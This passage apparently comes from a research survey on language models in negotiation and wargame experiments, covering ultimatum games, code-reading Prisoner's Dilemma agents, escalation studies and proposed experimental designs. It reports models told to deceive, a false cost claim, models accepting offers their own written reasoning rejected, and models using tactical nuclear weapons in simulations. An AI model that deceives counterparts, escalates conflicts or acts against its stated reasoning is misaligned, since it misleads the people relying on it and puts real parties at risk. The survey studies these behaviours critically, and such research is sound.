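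*Who Should Know What?* (2026) varied how much each side knew and allowed between two and six messages. One negotiation, between GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, included a false claim about costs. In a comparison covering 90 negotiations per model at each level of information, there were 11 cases in which a model accepted an offer that its own written explanation had recommended rejecting.

Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, told models what their negotiating partners wanted. The models understood this information early and accurately, but it did not reliably get them better deals. The final terms depended heavily on the opening offers. Requiring the models to state what they wanted in return for each concession did not make the deals more efficient.

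Models can also turn down a profitable deal because it is unfair, as people do. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum, and both get nothing if the other refuses. *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025) reports a mean offer of 41 out of 100 in a single round, and responders were much more likely to refuse low offers. A responder that cared only about money would accept any positive amount. But the researchers had given the models profiles based on surveys of real people, so the result may only show that models can imitate people well.

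### Models that read each other's code

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Swadesh Sistla and Max Kleiman-Weiner tested how well language models understand game-playing programs and how the models behave when they can read each other's programs. They first showed models 239 programs for playing the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time when the programs' names were hidden and 84 percent of the time when every name in the code was scrambled. A model that misreads one program in eight could still make a fatal mistake if it relied on such readings to decide whether to disarm.

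The researchers then had copies of another model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. Each program could read its opponent's code, and the models could rewrite their programs after every game. Each run consisted of ten games of ten rounds, and the researchers did ten runs. In each round, both programs scored 3 points if they cooperated and 1 if they defected, while a program that defected against a cooperating opponent scored 5.

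The researchers instructed some models to cooperate honestly, some to deceive when it helped, and some just to maximise their score. The deceptive models did not do much better than their opponents, and every type did best against a cooperative partner. In simulations where successful types spread, an entirely cooperative population was stable, and so was an entirely deceptive one. In a more complicated game about collecting coins, the models that only maximised their score took over the population.

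It is unclear how much of the cooperation came from reading code. Programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first game and relied more on past behaviour afterwards. Repeated play can support cooperation by itself, and the models' training data probably included strategies such as tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move. The experiment also had no binding promises about future programs, so it didn't test whether code could solve the problem of a rival that will be stronger next year.

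*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) treats language models as approximate interpreters of each other's programs, an idea it credits to Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner. This approach could avoid the need for identical code or a mathematical proof, but each interpretation would be only as reliable as the model producing it.

### What the results can show

The same family of models can look peaceful in one experiment and aggressive in another, so one game isn't enough to show that a model is generally either. Chupilkin's Sonnet started no wars in the basic game, while Payne's Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games. GPT-5 attacked more than any other model in Chupilkin's game, but GPT-5.2 was so restrained in Payne's games without deadlines that its opponents took advantage of it. Differences between model versions may explain part of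 this, but the games also had different rules and stories. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which used a game about the sovereignty of Greenland, also found that coercive wording could change models' behaviour even when they had mostly cooperated before.

Models might also fight because they imitate what people write about war. Rivera and colleagues suggest that research on international relations pays more attention to how conflicts escalate than to how they calm down, and that models may have learned this emphasis. Rivera and colleagues haven't tested this explanation. Even if the behaviour is imitation, it could affect a real crisis if a government used such a model.

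Another problem is that the models lose nothing when an imaginary city is destroyed, so the losses from war exist only as words in the prompt. Rivera and colleagues told the models that their actions would have real-world consequences, but nation names like Red and Purple may have revealed that the scenario was fictional. The lack of stakes is a serious problem for predicting how AI systems with their own goals would behave. It is less serious for predicting how systems would negotiate on behalf of states, because those systems might also have no personal stake in the outcome.

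The models' written reasoning doesn't settle which explanation is right. Chupilkin treats it as text the models produced under instructions, not as a clear view of how they decide. Some accepted offers contradicted the models' explanations, which supports this caution.

Small samples also limit the evidence, especially on rare disasters. Sonnet kept the peace in all 20 of its basic games, but a model that starts a war in 14 percent of games would still have about a 5 percent chance of getting through 20 games without one. There is also little sign so far that more capable models are more peaceful. GPT-5 fought more often than GPT-5 Mini in every version where they differed, although it may have been better at spotting that attacking is the better move in a single round.

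### A better experiment

Chupilkin suggests adding hidden information and shifting power to future games. Researchers could do this with the standard bargaining model, which predicts how often war should occur. They could give two AI models a prize worth 1 to divide, tell them each side's chance of winning and cost of war, and let them exchange offers before either could attack. With nothing hidden and no advantage in attacking first, every war would be a bargaining failure, and researchers could check whether each one came from a bad offer or the refusal of a good one.

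Researchers could then hide B's cost of war from A. In the earlier example, where that cost ranges from 0 to 0.4, A's best demand leads to war 37.5 percent of the time. Doubling both sides' costs should leave this rate unchanged, while adding a known 0.1 to each should cut it to 12.5 percent. About 50 games per condition would usually be enough to detect a drop that large. A model that went to war less often in both cases would be responding to the size of the costs more than the theory predicts.

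An experiment on preventive war would have to change the actual odds of winning between rounds. In the two-year example, B should attack if its chance of winning will fall from 80 to 20 percent, but not if it will fall only to 60 percent. Researchers could then rerun the 20 percent case and let A make a binding promise. If A promised enough to make peace better for B than war and B still attacked, distrust of A's promises would not explain the attack.

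Each version should describe the same payoffs in several ways, such as a war between states, a dispute between companies and an abstract game with no story. If the amount of fighting changed greatly with the description, the results would reflect the models' associations with war more than their response to its costs.

Giving the models something to lose would be harder. Researchers could, for example, have two agents work on long tasks that both need computing time from a shared budget, in an environment isolated from real systems. The agents could agree on how to divide the budget, or fight over it and destroy part of it. A fight would leave each agent less able to finish its own task, and researchers could vary how much it destroyed without mentioning war.
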